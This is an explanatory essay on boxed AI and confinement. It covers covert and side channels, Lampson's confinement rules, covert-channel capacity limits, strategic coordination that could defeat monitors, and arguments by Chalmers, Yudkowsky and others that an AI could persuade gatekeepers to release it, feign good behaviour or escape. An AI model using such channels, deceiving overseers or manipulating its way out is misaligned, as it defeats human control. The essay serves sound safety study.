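# How communication with a boxed AI lets information, and the AI itself, leak out

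## What a boxed AI is, and what it means for it to leak

A boxed AI is an AI system that its operators have cut off from the outside world, except for a few communication channels they allow. The box may be an unconnected computer in a locked room, software that stops a program from reaching the network, or both. Some writers call this AI containment or AI confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats all these terms as equivalent. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Boxing has always faced the objection that an AI people can talk to already affects the world through them.

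A boxed AI might, for example, run on one computer with no network connection. People type questions into a chat window, the AI types answers, and the designers have provided no other way in or out. An AI like this, which is allowed only to answer questions, is an *oracle*. Everyone who runs, questions, tests or watches it is an *overseer*. An overseer who can also release the AI or give it more access is a *gatekeeper*. One person may fill both roles in a small laboratory, but in a large one, dozens of people might read the answers while only two or three could plug in a network cable.

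Strong walls alone can't guarantee that an AI stays boxed, because a person decides when the box opens. The AI boxing entry on LessWrong, an online forum with its own encyclopedia, lists two challenges: preventing the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing someone to let it out.

### Why anyone would build one

Developers usually box an AI to test it. They cannot learn what a new system does without running it, and running a capable enough system may be dangerous. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) imagine developers training an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks, to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them skip levels and even run their own code inside the game, so the AI finds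 such bugs too. To get a score larger than the game can store, it then finds faults in the software that runs the game, and ends up running code on the server underneath. There it might discover the internet, and other games of Mario with low scores. The AI need not be hostile for this to happen, or even know at the outset that people exist.

On this account, a container has to stop the system from tampering with its surroundings and keep the test results reliable. The AI should have no control over the logs that developers read, and every test should start from a clean machine. An AI that can tell it is being tested may have reason to pass even if it lacks the property the test is meant to detect, and disconnecting it from the network doesn't change that. Containers also can't fully remove a circular problem, which is that developers may be able to find out whether an AI is safe to test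 only by testing it.

The other reason to box an AI is that people who do not trust it may still want its answers, and a box seems to let them get those answers at lower risk. Babcock and his co-authors do not expect this to work indefinitely. Their 2017 guidelines describe containment as a tool for the period in which developers build and check more robust safety properties. One is *value learning*, in which the AI learns what people value and furthers it. Another is *corrigibility*, in which the AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AI with both properties would not need a box, but Babcock and his colleagues think developers are very unlikely to get them right on the first try.

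### Channels, bits and capacity

A *channel* is anything through which a change on one side of the box can affect the other side. The chat window provides two, one for questions going in and one for answers coming out. These are *legitimate channels* because the designers intended them for communication. A *covert channel* is one that can carry information even though nobody intended it for communication. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) drew this distinction for ordinary computer programs.

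The oracle has a covert channel in the timing of its replies. If it can answer either at once or after five seconds, the delay can carry a message to an observer who knows the code or can work it out, even though the words on the screen are the same. An overseer who thinks the computer is just slow would miss the message, but a program that later reads the time stamps might detect it. Babcock and colleagues also mention physical examples. A computer with no network connection still gives off radio-frequency signals, which a program could alter by changing details of its computation, and data left on a disk after one test could reach the AI in the next.

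A *bit* is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so if the oracle may only answer yes or no, each answer carries at most 1 bit. If it must pick one answer from a list of N, each answer carries at most log₂ N bits, which is the number of times one must halve the list to leave a single item. For a list of 1,024 answers, the limit is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Bits from successive answers add up as the number of possible messages multiplies, so ten yes/no answers can pick out one message in 1,024, and twenty can pick out one in 1,048,576.

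These figures are upper limits, because an answer that the overseers already expect gives them less information. If they are 90% sure that the oracle will say yes, its reply carries an average of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. The *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can carry, measured in bits per use or per second.

Free text greatly increases how much information an answer can carry. English-language keyboards produce 95 printable characters, counting the space, so a 1,000-character reply could in principle carry about 6,570 bits. Readable English carries much less, since each letter makes the next easier to guess, but still far more than a yes or a no. Covert channels add to the total. If a yes/no oracle can also choose among four delays that an observer can tell apart, its timing carries up to 2 more bits, which raises the capacity from 1 bit per answer to 3.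 To keep it at 1 bit, overseers have to remove the oracle's control over timing, for instance by showing every answer exactly one minute after the question.

A channel's capacity limits how many different messages can get through, but not what people do in response. For example, a yes-or-no answer to whether a new vaccine is safe carries at most 1 bit, yet it could change what millions of people do.

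### What can leave the box

*Leaking out* means that information, influence or the system itself passes from the box to the outside world. A measure that stops one kind of leak may have no effect on another.

Information leaves the box whenever the oracle answers a question, which is usually what people built it to do. The problem is that a reply can also carry information they did not ask for. It might include a confidential fact from the AI's training text, or hide a message in its choice of words. Wherever "big" and "large" would both fit, for example, the choice between them can carry one bit. Richer output leaves more room for this. An AI that produces images could hide messages in them, as Babcock and colleagues point out, or could create an image that exploits a flaw in the software that processes it.

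Influence leaks out of the box when a person does what the AI's output was aimed at bringing about. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* gives a clear example. It is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In the example, an AI talks to one person, Alice, through whom people hope to obtain new technology. To build things that no human could have designed, Alice must take many steps she does not fully understand, which in effect makes her the AI's arms and legs. This can happen without any secret passing between them and without Alice being gullible, because she is doing the job the box was set up for.

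The AI itself can leave if a gatekeeper releases it, by connecting its computer to a network or giving it new powers. It can also leave as a copy, even if the original stays disconnected in its box. A trained model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware.

*Escape* is a narrower term than leaking out. It means that the AI gains access to the outside world without its operators' authorisation. An AI escapes if a single gatekeeper, after a long conversation with it, puts it online against the laboratory's rules, or if it reaches the network through a fault in the chat software without human help. It does not escape if the laboratory decides to put it online after testing it.

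One kind of leak can lead to another. Suppose the oracle correctly tells a gatekeeper that a certain medicine would help the gatekeeper's sick daughter, and that it could finish designing the medicine if it had access to a laboratory's computers. This remark leaks information. If the gatekeeper acts on it, the oracle has also influenced the world outside the box, and if the gatekeeper connects it to the laboratory's computers, the oracle itself has got out.

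### What gets in

To make that remark, the AI would have to know about the daughter. *Leaking in* means that information about the world or the overseers reaches the AI, and this happens even when nobody tells the AI anything on purpose.

A boxed AI can learn from the questions people ask it. Someone who asks about the side effects of a drug reveals that people take drugs, which illness is on their mind and roughly how much medicine they know. A follow-up question shows which part of the last answer the reader doubted. Over a long exchange, the AI can try one approach, see how the person responds and adjust its next reply, which it could not do if the questions were fixed in advance. Babcock and colleagues conclude that an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations, and that above a still higher level, people should handle even its log files with great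 care.

Training text usually reveals much more. A model trained on books and web pages has learned from many descriptions of how people bargain, flatter, threaten and give in, and possibly from discussions of AI boxes.

The AI can also learn from the box itself. It could infer from a limit of ten words per answer that the designers worry about longer ones. Quirks in the software could give it clues about who wrote the software and what faults it is likely to have. Designers try hardest to conceal their *tripwires*, which are checks that shut the AI down if it does something forbidden, because an AI that knew exactly where they were might avoid them. The 2017 guidelines therefore call for developers to work out which information they should keep from an AI, and which information it could use for *social engineering*, the security term for manipulating people into giving access.

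Withholding information from an oracle makes it less useful. An oracle that has read nothing about medicine will not readily know a gatekeeper's weak points, but it will also answer medical questions poorly.

### Useful boxes and sealed boxes

It is easy to make a box that lets nothing out. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of burying the computers under a dozen meters of concrete and letting nobody near them, which would make the AI "safe, but useless". To benefit from the AI, people have to receive something from it and act on it, and then the box is no longer sealed. The book draws the strong conclusion that anyone who lets the AI affect the world in order to use it loses the safety.

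Babcock and colleagues sort containment into three levels by how much it hinders the AI or its developers. Light containment is about as much trouble as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or the work on it, and heavy containment severely reduces the AI's usefulness. Limiting an AI to a small number of multiple-choice answers counts as heavy. They think this limit would be effective against an AI that might persuade someone to let it out, but would make the AI much harder to develop and study. They want to know how much protection lighter measures can provide.

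Much of this disagreement depends on whether people can check the answers they receive. Suppose the overseers ask the oracle which of 1,024 numbered keys opens a lock. The answer carries 10 bits, and they can test it by turning the key. A wrong answer wastes a moment, and a right one gives them little beyond what they wanted. The argument about Alice is much stronger when the answer is a design for a machine that nobody understands, because the only real test is to build the machine. People who hope for a superintelligent AI mostly want answers of this second kind, so the cases that are easy to check offer them limited reassurance.

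Current AI models are far less isolated than the sealed, guarded machine people once imagined. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human text and routinely give them tools, such as web access and the ability to run code. Boxes are now used mainly as *sandboxes*, restricted computing environments in which developers train and test models.

*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says evaluators use sandboxes to observe what a model can do while avoiding harm in the real world, which is close to the purpose described in the older literature. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model calls for, such as editing a presentation, with internet access turned off for some tasks. OpenAI published it after its models got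 past such limits during tests in July 2026.

AISI classifies a sandbox's isolation by three things: which tools the model may use and whether it may run code, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and which outside systems the model can reach over a network. The classification does not cover the person who reads what the model writes.

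## Lampson's confined program and the channels nobody meant to open

A software box is hard to seal even when the AI has no reader to persuade. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, described this problem in 1973 for ordinary programs that share a computer, and people who write about AI boxes still use his terms.

### The customer, the service and the bill

Suppose a patient wants to check her medical record for dangerous drug combinations, using a company's program on a computer that many people share. In Lampson's terms, the patient's side is the *customer*, the program is the *service*, and the company is the service's *owner*. The service has to read the record, but the owner has no right to see it. Designers in 1973 already knew how to keep the service away from files that the customer had not opened to it, but they did not know how to stop it from leaking the data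 it was allowed to read.

The service could harm the patient by doing its job badly, but then she could use the wrong output as evidence to claim her money back. If it passed her record to the company, she would probably never find out. Lampson called the task of preventing this the *confinement problem*: how to run any program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller.

Some of the leaks Lampson listed are crude. The service could save the record in one of its owner's files, or send it as a message to another of the owner's programs. The operating system can block these routes fairly easily once its designers have found every place where data can be stored. Other leaks are harder to see. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, so the service can signal the owner's program by opening and closing a file. It can also switch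 between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which makes the shared machine faster or slower for everyone else. Other people's work adds noise to that signal, but Lampson pointed out that information theory provides codes that get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero, though the message may take a very long time.

The bill is a different problem because the owner must get a copy to be paid. If the amount can be anything from $100.00 to $110.23, there are 1,024 possible bills, and each can carry up to 10 bits. A charge of $104.17 would look ordinary to the patient, but a company with a suitable code could learn from it which of 1,024 illnesses she has. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that cutting it to zero would take much more. He classed the bill as a legitimate channel, because it is meant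 to communicate a price, and classed the service's effect on the machine's speed as a covert channel.

### Four rules and a cheaper alternative

Lampson first required a confined program to be memoryless, so that it could not store one customer's data and release it during a later call. He then gave four rules.

*Total isolation* means that the confined program calls no other program. This would be enough to confine it, but it is impractical. Even reading a file involves a call to the operating system, and the file example shows that calls that look harmless can leak information. The operating system also divides the machine's time among programs without being called, which is how the confined program affects the speed of the others.

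*Transitivity* is more permissive. It lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined, or if the customer trusts it not to leak her data or help others leak it. She has to trust the operating system, because nothing else on the machine can confine it. Its designers then have to find and block every path through it by which her data could leak.

*Masking* lets the customer determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. She works out the bill herself, for example, so the service cannot hide a message in the amount. Industrial purchasing already worked this way, though Lampson admitted that the idea sounds absurd. The vendor published its prices, the buyer sent an order with the total filled in, and the vendor could refuse it.

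*Enforcement* requires the operating system to keep the service's use of covert channels within the customer's specifications. If she specifies a steady load on the machine, the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate dummy disk activity to hide variations in the program's load.

Lampson considered enforcement simple in concept but thought it might take a lot of resources. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels as a less demanding alternative. That approach applies only to known channels, and he doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

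Only part of this carries over to an AI box. Overseers can mask the timing of an oracle's replies with a fixed delay, but they cannot mask the replies themselves, because that would require specifying the right answer in advance, and then they would have no reason to ask. Lampson did not face this difficulty because his service was free to tell its caller anything, whereas a boxed AI's replies may put the caller at risk.

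### From programs to AI

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2011) adapted Lampson's problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity*. He defined the *AI confinement problem* as keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever is in charge authorises it. This is broader than Lampson's version because it covers information going in as well as out, and applies even to the person asking the questions.

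In *The AI containment problem*, an essay for general readers, Yampolskiy repeats the four rules and gives the processor's cooling fan as an example of a covert channel. An AI that can control the fan could send a message in Morse code by changing the fan's speed. If a listener could tell a fast fan from a slow one once every ten seconds, the fan would carry up to 0.1 bits per second, or 8,640 bits a day, about 1,080 characters of plain text. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can confine an AI securely for long, and he offers his proposals, including a restriction to "safe questions", as a way to gain time.

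Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy later added to the list of channels. Besides radio signals and images, they considered the format in which people view an AI's output. In slides on the subject, Babcock and colleagues point out that text on a screen can act as more than text. The program that displays it may treat certain sequences of characters as instructions, for instance to change a colour. Faults in such programs have sometimes allowed displayed text to run commands on the reader's computer, so limiting an AI to text restricts it less than one might expect. Two experiments on one machine can also affect each other's speed, so Babcock and colleagues want a container to keep tests that run at the same time from communicating.

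Babcock and colleagues also mention speculation that an AI might exploit unknown physics through its choice of computations, or write log entries that take over the mind of whoever reads them. They were more worried about ordinary software faults. Every major sandboxing or virtualization product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. (Virtualization runs one operating system inside another to keep them apart.) For output that has to leave the box, they suggest adding noise to destroy hidden messages and controlling how people view it. Noise works better on a picture, which can lose some detail, than on a computer program, where one changed character may matter.

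### How slow is slow enough

If some covert channels have to stay, someone must decide how much they may carry. The US Department of Defense did this for computers that handled classified information. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of its 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers, classed a covert channel faster than 100 bits per second as high-capacity, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as normal output. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system was also supposed to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds, the rate of the imaginary fan.

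A 1993 guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government manuals on computer security, turned these numbers into a procedure. Designers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second if they can. They should slow the remaining ones to 1 bit per second or less, monitor those above 0.1, and ignore anything slower. On many systems, for example, each new program received the next number in a sequence, so one program could tell from a gap in the numbers whether another had just started a new program. That channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second, and assigning the numbers at random made it negligible with almost no loss of performance. Monitoring is more limited because a record may show that someone used a channel but not what they sent, which the sender can encrypt.

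The guide also states that the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second are not based on any specific policy, and two of its examples show why no single limit would suit every system. In one, a computer holds up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that counted as high, would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. The guide treats this threat as negligible. In the other example, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a whole key in under 11 minutes, leaving it exposed for most of the time it was in use. The suggested limit for that system is 0.002 bits per second, at which a key would be out of date by the time it had leaked.

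A year later, Moskowitz and Kang (1994), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, showed in *Covert Channels* that a channel with zero capacity can still be dangerous, because capacity is a long-run average rate and a secret can be short. Their example is a noiseless channel in which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. The first bit takes 1 unit of time, the second 2, the third 4, and so on, so sending n bits takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 units. The average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. But a 4-bit message still gets through without error in 15 units.

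Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to be used alongside capacity. It would specify how long a covert message a system may let through, in what time and with what accuracy. This suits a case like the encryption key much better than a general limit on capacity does, but designers would still have to know in advance which short messages would do damage.

Covert channels are now a minor item in official guidance. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the entry on them from the current US catalogue of security controls. The entry calls for a search for possible covert channels and an estimate of their maximum bandwidth, but it sets no limit on that bandwidth. It is not in the standard packages of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems.

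### What encrypted conversations give away

Information can also leak when nobody is trying to send it, through what engineers call a *side channel*. They have long known that a device's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing can reveal the secret keys inside it. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) found a side channel in people's conversations with AI over the internet.

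A chatbot usually sends its reply in small pieces as it produces them. Encryption hides the content of each piece but not its length, since the encrypted version is longer than the original by a constant amount. Anyone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider or a person on the same café Wi-Fi, can see the size of each packet and the time between packets. McDonald and Bar Or asked whether this pattern was enough to reveal a conversation's topic.

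They chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They asked a chatbot each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They trained classifiers on these recordings to pick out the money-laundering conversations, keeping back 20 of the 100 versions for testing. They did this for 28 models from major providers.

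The main score combines *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with *recall*, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier would score 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, and the lowest result for any model was 71%. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, for instance, the score was 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone.

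Money laundering would come up far less often on a real network than it did in the experiment, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well a spy would do if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned it. For 17 models, they projected that a spy could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. They rightly advise caution with these projections. A classifier that wrongly flagged none of 11,716 background questions might still flag one in 5,000 over a longer period. With one target in 10,000 conversations, that would produce two false alarms for every target conversation, including the many that the spy missed.

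The remedies they tested helped only partly. On GPT-4o mini, where they helped unusually little, adding random padding to the packets lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending the reply in groups of five pieces lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, although grouping worked much better on most other models. Mixing in fake packets helped about as much as padding, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the measurements, while some other providers declined to. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques.

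In this case the designers had protected the words but not their timing. The spy also needs very little information. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, learning whether a particular conversation is about it yields only about 0.0015 bits on average. But for someone whose government watches for a forbidden topic, whether a conversation touches on that topic could be the only fact about it that matters.

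### When one bit is enough

No one chose what leaked from those conversations. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026), a researcher at the University of Oxford, considers what changes when the sender can choose what leaks. He returns to Lampson's customer, service and owner, but the billing routine is now part of a complicated proprietary program that the customer can neither inspect nor run herself. She can tell whether a bill is plausible, but not whether it is exactly right, so she can no longer mask it.

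The classical limit on leakage remains. If each message can carry at most C bits and the service sends n messages, the owner can learn at most C × n bits about the customer's data. Schroeder de Witt accepts this limit but objects to a conclusion people draw from it, that a small leak can do only a little harm.

He argues that the conclusion fails when the service and the owner share common knowledge about the world and are *strategic*, meaning that they can reason about what to send and how to interpret it. Common knowledge can produce what economists call a Schelling point, a choice that people make without consulting each other because each expects the others to make it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange town might both go to the main railway station. Similarly, a service and its owner could both see which fact about a customer would damage her most. They don't have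 to use the channel to agree on the subject, so they can use all of it to send the answer.

Suppose the patient's record contains 10,000 bits and she would accept a bill of either $100 or $101. The bill then has 1 bit of slack, so the service's owner can learn at most 0.01% of the record. If a faulty program leaked one bit at random, the owner might get a single binary digit of an old blood-pressure reading, with no idea what it referred to. A strategic service could charge $101 if the patient has epilepsy and $100 if she does not. That leak is still only 0.01% of the record, but she could lose her job over it if she drives for a living.

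Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would allow a limit on capacity to support a conclusion about harm:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge or other means of coordination that would make a harmful fact stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey it.

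The last of these is often easy to meet when the harm is spread over a large amount of data, as with the satellite images, but much harder for a diagnosis. If 1 patient in 100 has epilepsy, the entropy of that fact is −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits, so even a bill that could leak 0.1 bits would fail the test. A leak just below 0.08 bits would not be very reassuring either, since the owner could still make a much better guess than before. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets the stricter requirement that the channel carry almost no information about the damaging fact.

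Parts of this argument are old. The 1993 guide's encryption key and the small message criterion both rest on the point that a short message can be serious, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges other research that measures a leak by its value to an adversary. A dishonest company could have written a rule about epilepsy into an ordinary billing program in 1973. But someone would have had to write that rule, and an inspector with access to the code might have found it. A capable AI could settle on the rule by itself, and another AI belonging to its owner could guess it, without the rule appearing anywhere in the code.

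He thinks that systems of AI agents based on language models are naturally exposed to this problem. Nobody can fully specify how a trained model will behave, and outsiders usually cannot predict which conventions a group of models will develop. He cites experiments in which language models playing coordination games reliably settled on the same conventions. Under stated cryptographic assumptions, a monitor with realistic computing power also cannot distinguish some covert channels from ordinary output. The note shows that a small leak can do more than a small amount of harm, but it reports no new experiment and so does not show how often this would happen in practice.

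Schroeder de Witt expects more capable AI to benefit overseers and agents unevenly. Overseers would get better monitors, but these mostly help them find channels and reduce the channels' capacity, and he has already argued that reduced capacity may not reduce the harm. More capable agents are better at choosing what to send. Some of the overseers' usual tests might also stop working. For example, an overseer can pose as an accomplice to see whether an agent responds to a secret signal, but agents that can verify who sent a message would ignore the impostor. He does not measure how much each side benefits, and the balance could differ a good deal between systems.

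He proposes designing systems so that whatever still gets through cannot cause unacceptable harm, and paying attention to the agents' incentives and to what they know in common. He concedes that it is far from clear how anyone would regulate common knowledge. A flat monthly fee could be a simple remedy for the patient's bill, because the service would no longer choose the amount.

The argument also depends on a receiver, which a lone boxed AI may not have. The patient's bill works as a signal only because the owner receives it and can interpret the two amounts. If a boxed AI sent Morse code by varying the speed of its cooling fan, a technician might assume the fan was faulty and replace it, and the AI might never learn whether anyone had understood. Preliminary work that Schroeder de Witt cites suggests that agents acting independently coordinate better when they have shared materials, repeated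 contact and common knowledge, all of which overseers can try to restrict. A second copy of the same model would be a more likely receiver than a stranger, because both copies have had the same training. Overseers who use one copy to check another's output might therefore be giving the AI the receiver it needs. The overseers are also receivers, and an AI can reach them in plain English through the legitimate channel.

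## Chalmers's argument that no useful box is leakproof

A boxed AI's overseers can act on what they read. The philosopher David Chalmers used this fact to argue, in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, that a box cannot be both useful and leakproof. He also concluded that keeping an AI contained requires keeping information about people out of the box.

The paper is about an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a more capable one. Chalmers wanted people to check such systems before giving them access to the world, and he suggested doing so in a virtual world simulated on a computer. The AI could act freely there without affecting anything real, while its makers watched. Ideally, nothing the AI could do inside that world would let anything out. Chalmers called this ideal the *leakproof singularity* and argued that nobody could achieve it.

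### The argument in six steps

Chalmers did not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them.
2. The least effect it can have is that they observe it.
3. Observing it lets some information out of the virtual world.
4. People decide whether the AI gets more access to the real world, for example by connecting it to the internet.
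5. An AI that can model those people well enough can choose what they observe so that they let it out.
6. Some information about people always reaches the AI, and a superintelligent AI could build a good enough model from very little.

So if a superintelligent AI wants to leave a box that people find useful, it almost certainly will.

An AI can escape most easily if it can talk to its overseers. It can tell them about the diseases it would cure, and about the people who will die in the coming months unless it gets access to the outside world. Chalmers thought an AI could also get out without conversation. An AI that had only read human texts could work out how the people watching it think, and then behave inside its own world in whatever way would lead them to release it.

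The second half of the argument is therefore about the information that reaches the AI. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009), a blog report on a talk Chalmers gave the year before the paper, quotes him: "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in." Overseers would have to avoid talking to the AI, give it no texts about people and hide their reactions to what it does.

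Even then, some information about the designers gets in, because they built the world the AI lives in. If no two objects there ever came closer than a certain tiny distance, a physicist inside might guess that the world runs on a machine that stores numbers to a fixed precision. A fault in the weather might reveal what the programmers tend to overlook. Chalmers joked about an "unintelligent design" movement that would search such flaws for the creators' weaknesses. He advised designers to remove these quirks and any hint that the world was designed, but he expected a superintelligence to find some that they had missed. Even if it found none, it could still plan for the possibility that designers existed.

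### Does a leak let the system out?

The steps about observation are hard to dispute, but they prove little by themselves. A weather simulation also leaks information whenever someone reads the forecast, but that is no reason to think the simulation could escape.

Information can leak out of a box if the overseers might observe at least two different things. The AI can get out through its overseers only if it can produce an observation that would lead them to release it. Suppose that overseers run a virtual world only to learn whether its inhabitants end up cooperating or fighting. A light turns green or red to show the result, and a timer then destroys the machine. One bit has leaked out and may change what the overseers believe, but neither color would lead them to release an inhabitant, so no inhabitant can persuade them to, however clever it is.

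Chalmers's own box is different because people use it to decide whether to release the AI. The verdict "benign" is also a single bit, and by design it leads to release. An AI that behaved well only because it suspected it was being watched could get out while knowing almost nothing about its observers. His argument is therefore stronger for a box used in testing than for an oracle whose owners never intend to release it.

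Long replies make R hard to know, because nobody can check every possible text to confirm that none would change their mind. An overseer who promises never to release the AI, whatever it writes, is predicting their own behaviour.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later answer to commentators, Chalmers adds that the greatest danger comes from simulations that someone observes. He imagines superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulated universes running and gather statistics at the end. Those statistics still leak information, but one inhabitant can hardly change a figure averaged over millions of universes.

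The steps also call for very different amounts of intelligence. To offer a cure in exchange for access, an AI needs only a fair understanding of people, including that they fall ill and don't want to, and that some of them can grant access. Working out the psychology of unseen programmers from the quirks of a simulated world would take far more than human ability, but an AI that can read human texts can skip that work. Chalmers thought that even a somewhat superhuman AI could find many things to say that would persuade people. He was nearly certain only about an AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice. He cited Yudkowsky's role-play experiments, in which a person plays the AI, as evidence about weaker persuaders.

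I would put less weight on that near-certainty than he did.

An AI with complete knowledge of a gatekeeper would know which message would persuade the gatekeeper to release it, if any message would. Chalmers assumed that such a message exists. This is plausible for people who built the AI in the hope of cures, but much less so for someone who sees only a coloured light. His conclusion also applies only to an AI that wants to leave. His working assumption was that AI systems would have goals, which he granted might be a kind of anthropomorphism.

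### How much an AI could infer from very little

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argued that large conclusions can be drawn from small inputs. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in what looks like binary code. The flickering stops after a month and a half, at 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, about as much as the plain text of a novel. Scientists notice that the pattern almost repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid with 512 cells of 32 bits in each row. More grids follow at ten-year intervals. The scientists conclude that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional world, and infer much of its physics from how the objects move between pictures. Thousands of years later, they realise that some of the objects are the senders, who are trying to teach them the word for "rock".

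In this story, humanity is the boxed AI, and our universe runs on the senders' computer. People work out the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and then take over. All this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years on Earth.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But repeated halving shrinks that probability quickly, and the first grid has more than four million bits.

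The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replies that the bits have to carry relevant information. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them roughly ten billion times harder, so no webcam could detect the attraction. Extra frames soon stop helping, because the two-thousandth adds almost nothing to the first twenty. A simulation also need not follow the physics of the world outside it. titotal illustrates the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

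This reply is convincing about physics, but an AI trying to get released needs to know about people. Yudkowsky himself notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, so what the AI can learn depends on how closely its world reflects its makers. If they picked its rules at random from a list of 1,024 simple sets, the AI would learn nothing about them from the choice, though it might learn something from the list. It could learn a great deal about them from a virtual world with money, chairs and family quarrels.

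The captives in the story also have large advantages. They think about 60 billion times as fast as their keepers, who teach them on purpose, talk to them, connect them to a network and never become suspicious. The story is a good warning about a careless box, but it does not show how a superintelligence would fare in a box whose designers had tried to keep information out.

### An AI that arrives by radio

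An AI sent in a message from extraterrestrials might start out knowing nothing about people. *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) considers whether anyone could read such a message safely. People could print a simple message, such as a black-and-white picture, and study it on paper. A complex one would need a computer, which blurs the line between reading a message and running a program. Even TeX, which many scientists use to typeset equations, is a full programming language, and unpacking a compressed message means carrying out instructions that came with it.

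In their main scenario, the message contains an AI that promises to learn human language and answer questions. A cautious government runs it on a computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, and once its keepers accept, there is no clear limit to further trades. The keepers also have feelings and go home after work. If one of them tells the public about the AI, a movement or even a cult might demand its release, and a democratic government could find it hard to refuse. Chalmers's argument concerns the people watching the AI, but this pressure comes from people who have never communicated with it.

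Hippke and Learned assume that researchers run the code and talk to the AI, since otherwise the experiment would have no benefit. The conversation gives the AI the information about people that it lacked on arrival. They also argue that if there is some chance of escape in every period, the AI will get free eventually. This is true if the chance stays the same, but not if it shrinks fast enough. At a constant 1% a year, the AI has a 63% chance of escaping within a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. The keepers could also end the risk by using the bombs once they had their cure.

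Despite their paper's title, Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read an incoming message. They cannot rule out disaster, but they consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large.

### What a virtual world is still good for

Chalmers thought that a virtual world was probably hopeless against a superintelligence, but that it could give people time to observe the first AI systems without handing over control. He considered keeping an AI in a virtual world almost certainly safer than giving the same AI a body.

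Wood reports that Chalmers's maxims in his 2009 talk were to create AI in simulated worlds, with "no red pills" and "no external input", and to go slow. In the film *The Matrix*, taking a red pill lets a person leave a simulated world, so the maxim means that nothing the AI can do inside should lead outside. By 2010, "no external input" had become "minimize input", which fits his admission that some input is unavoidable. One way to go slow is to design the first systems so that they strongly prefer not to create successors, which gives people time to study each generation before the next.

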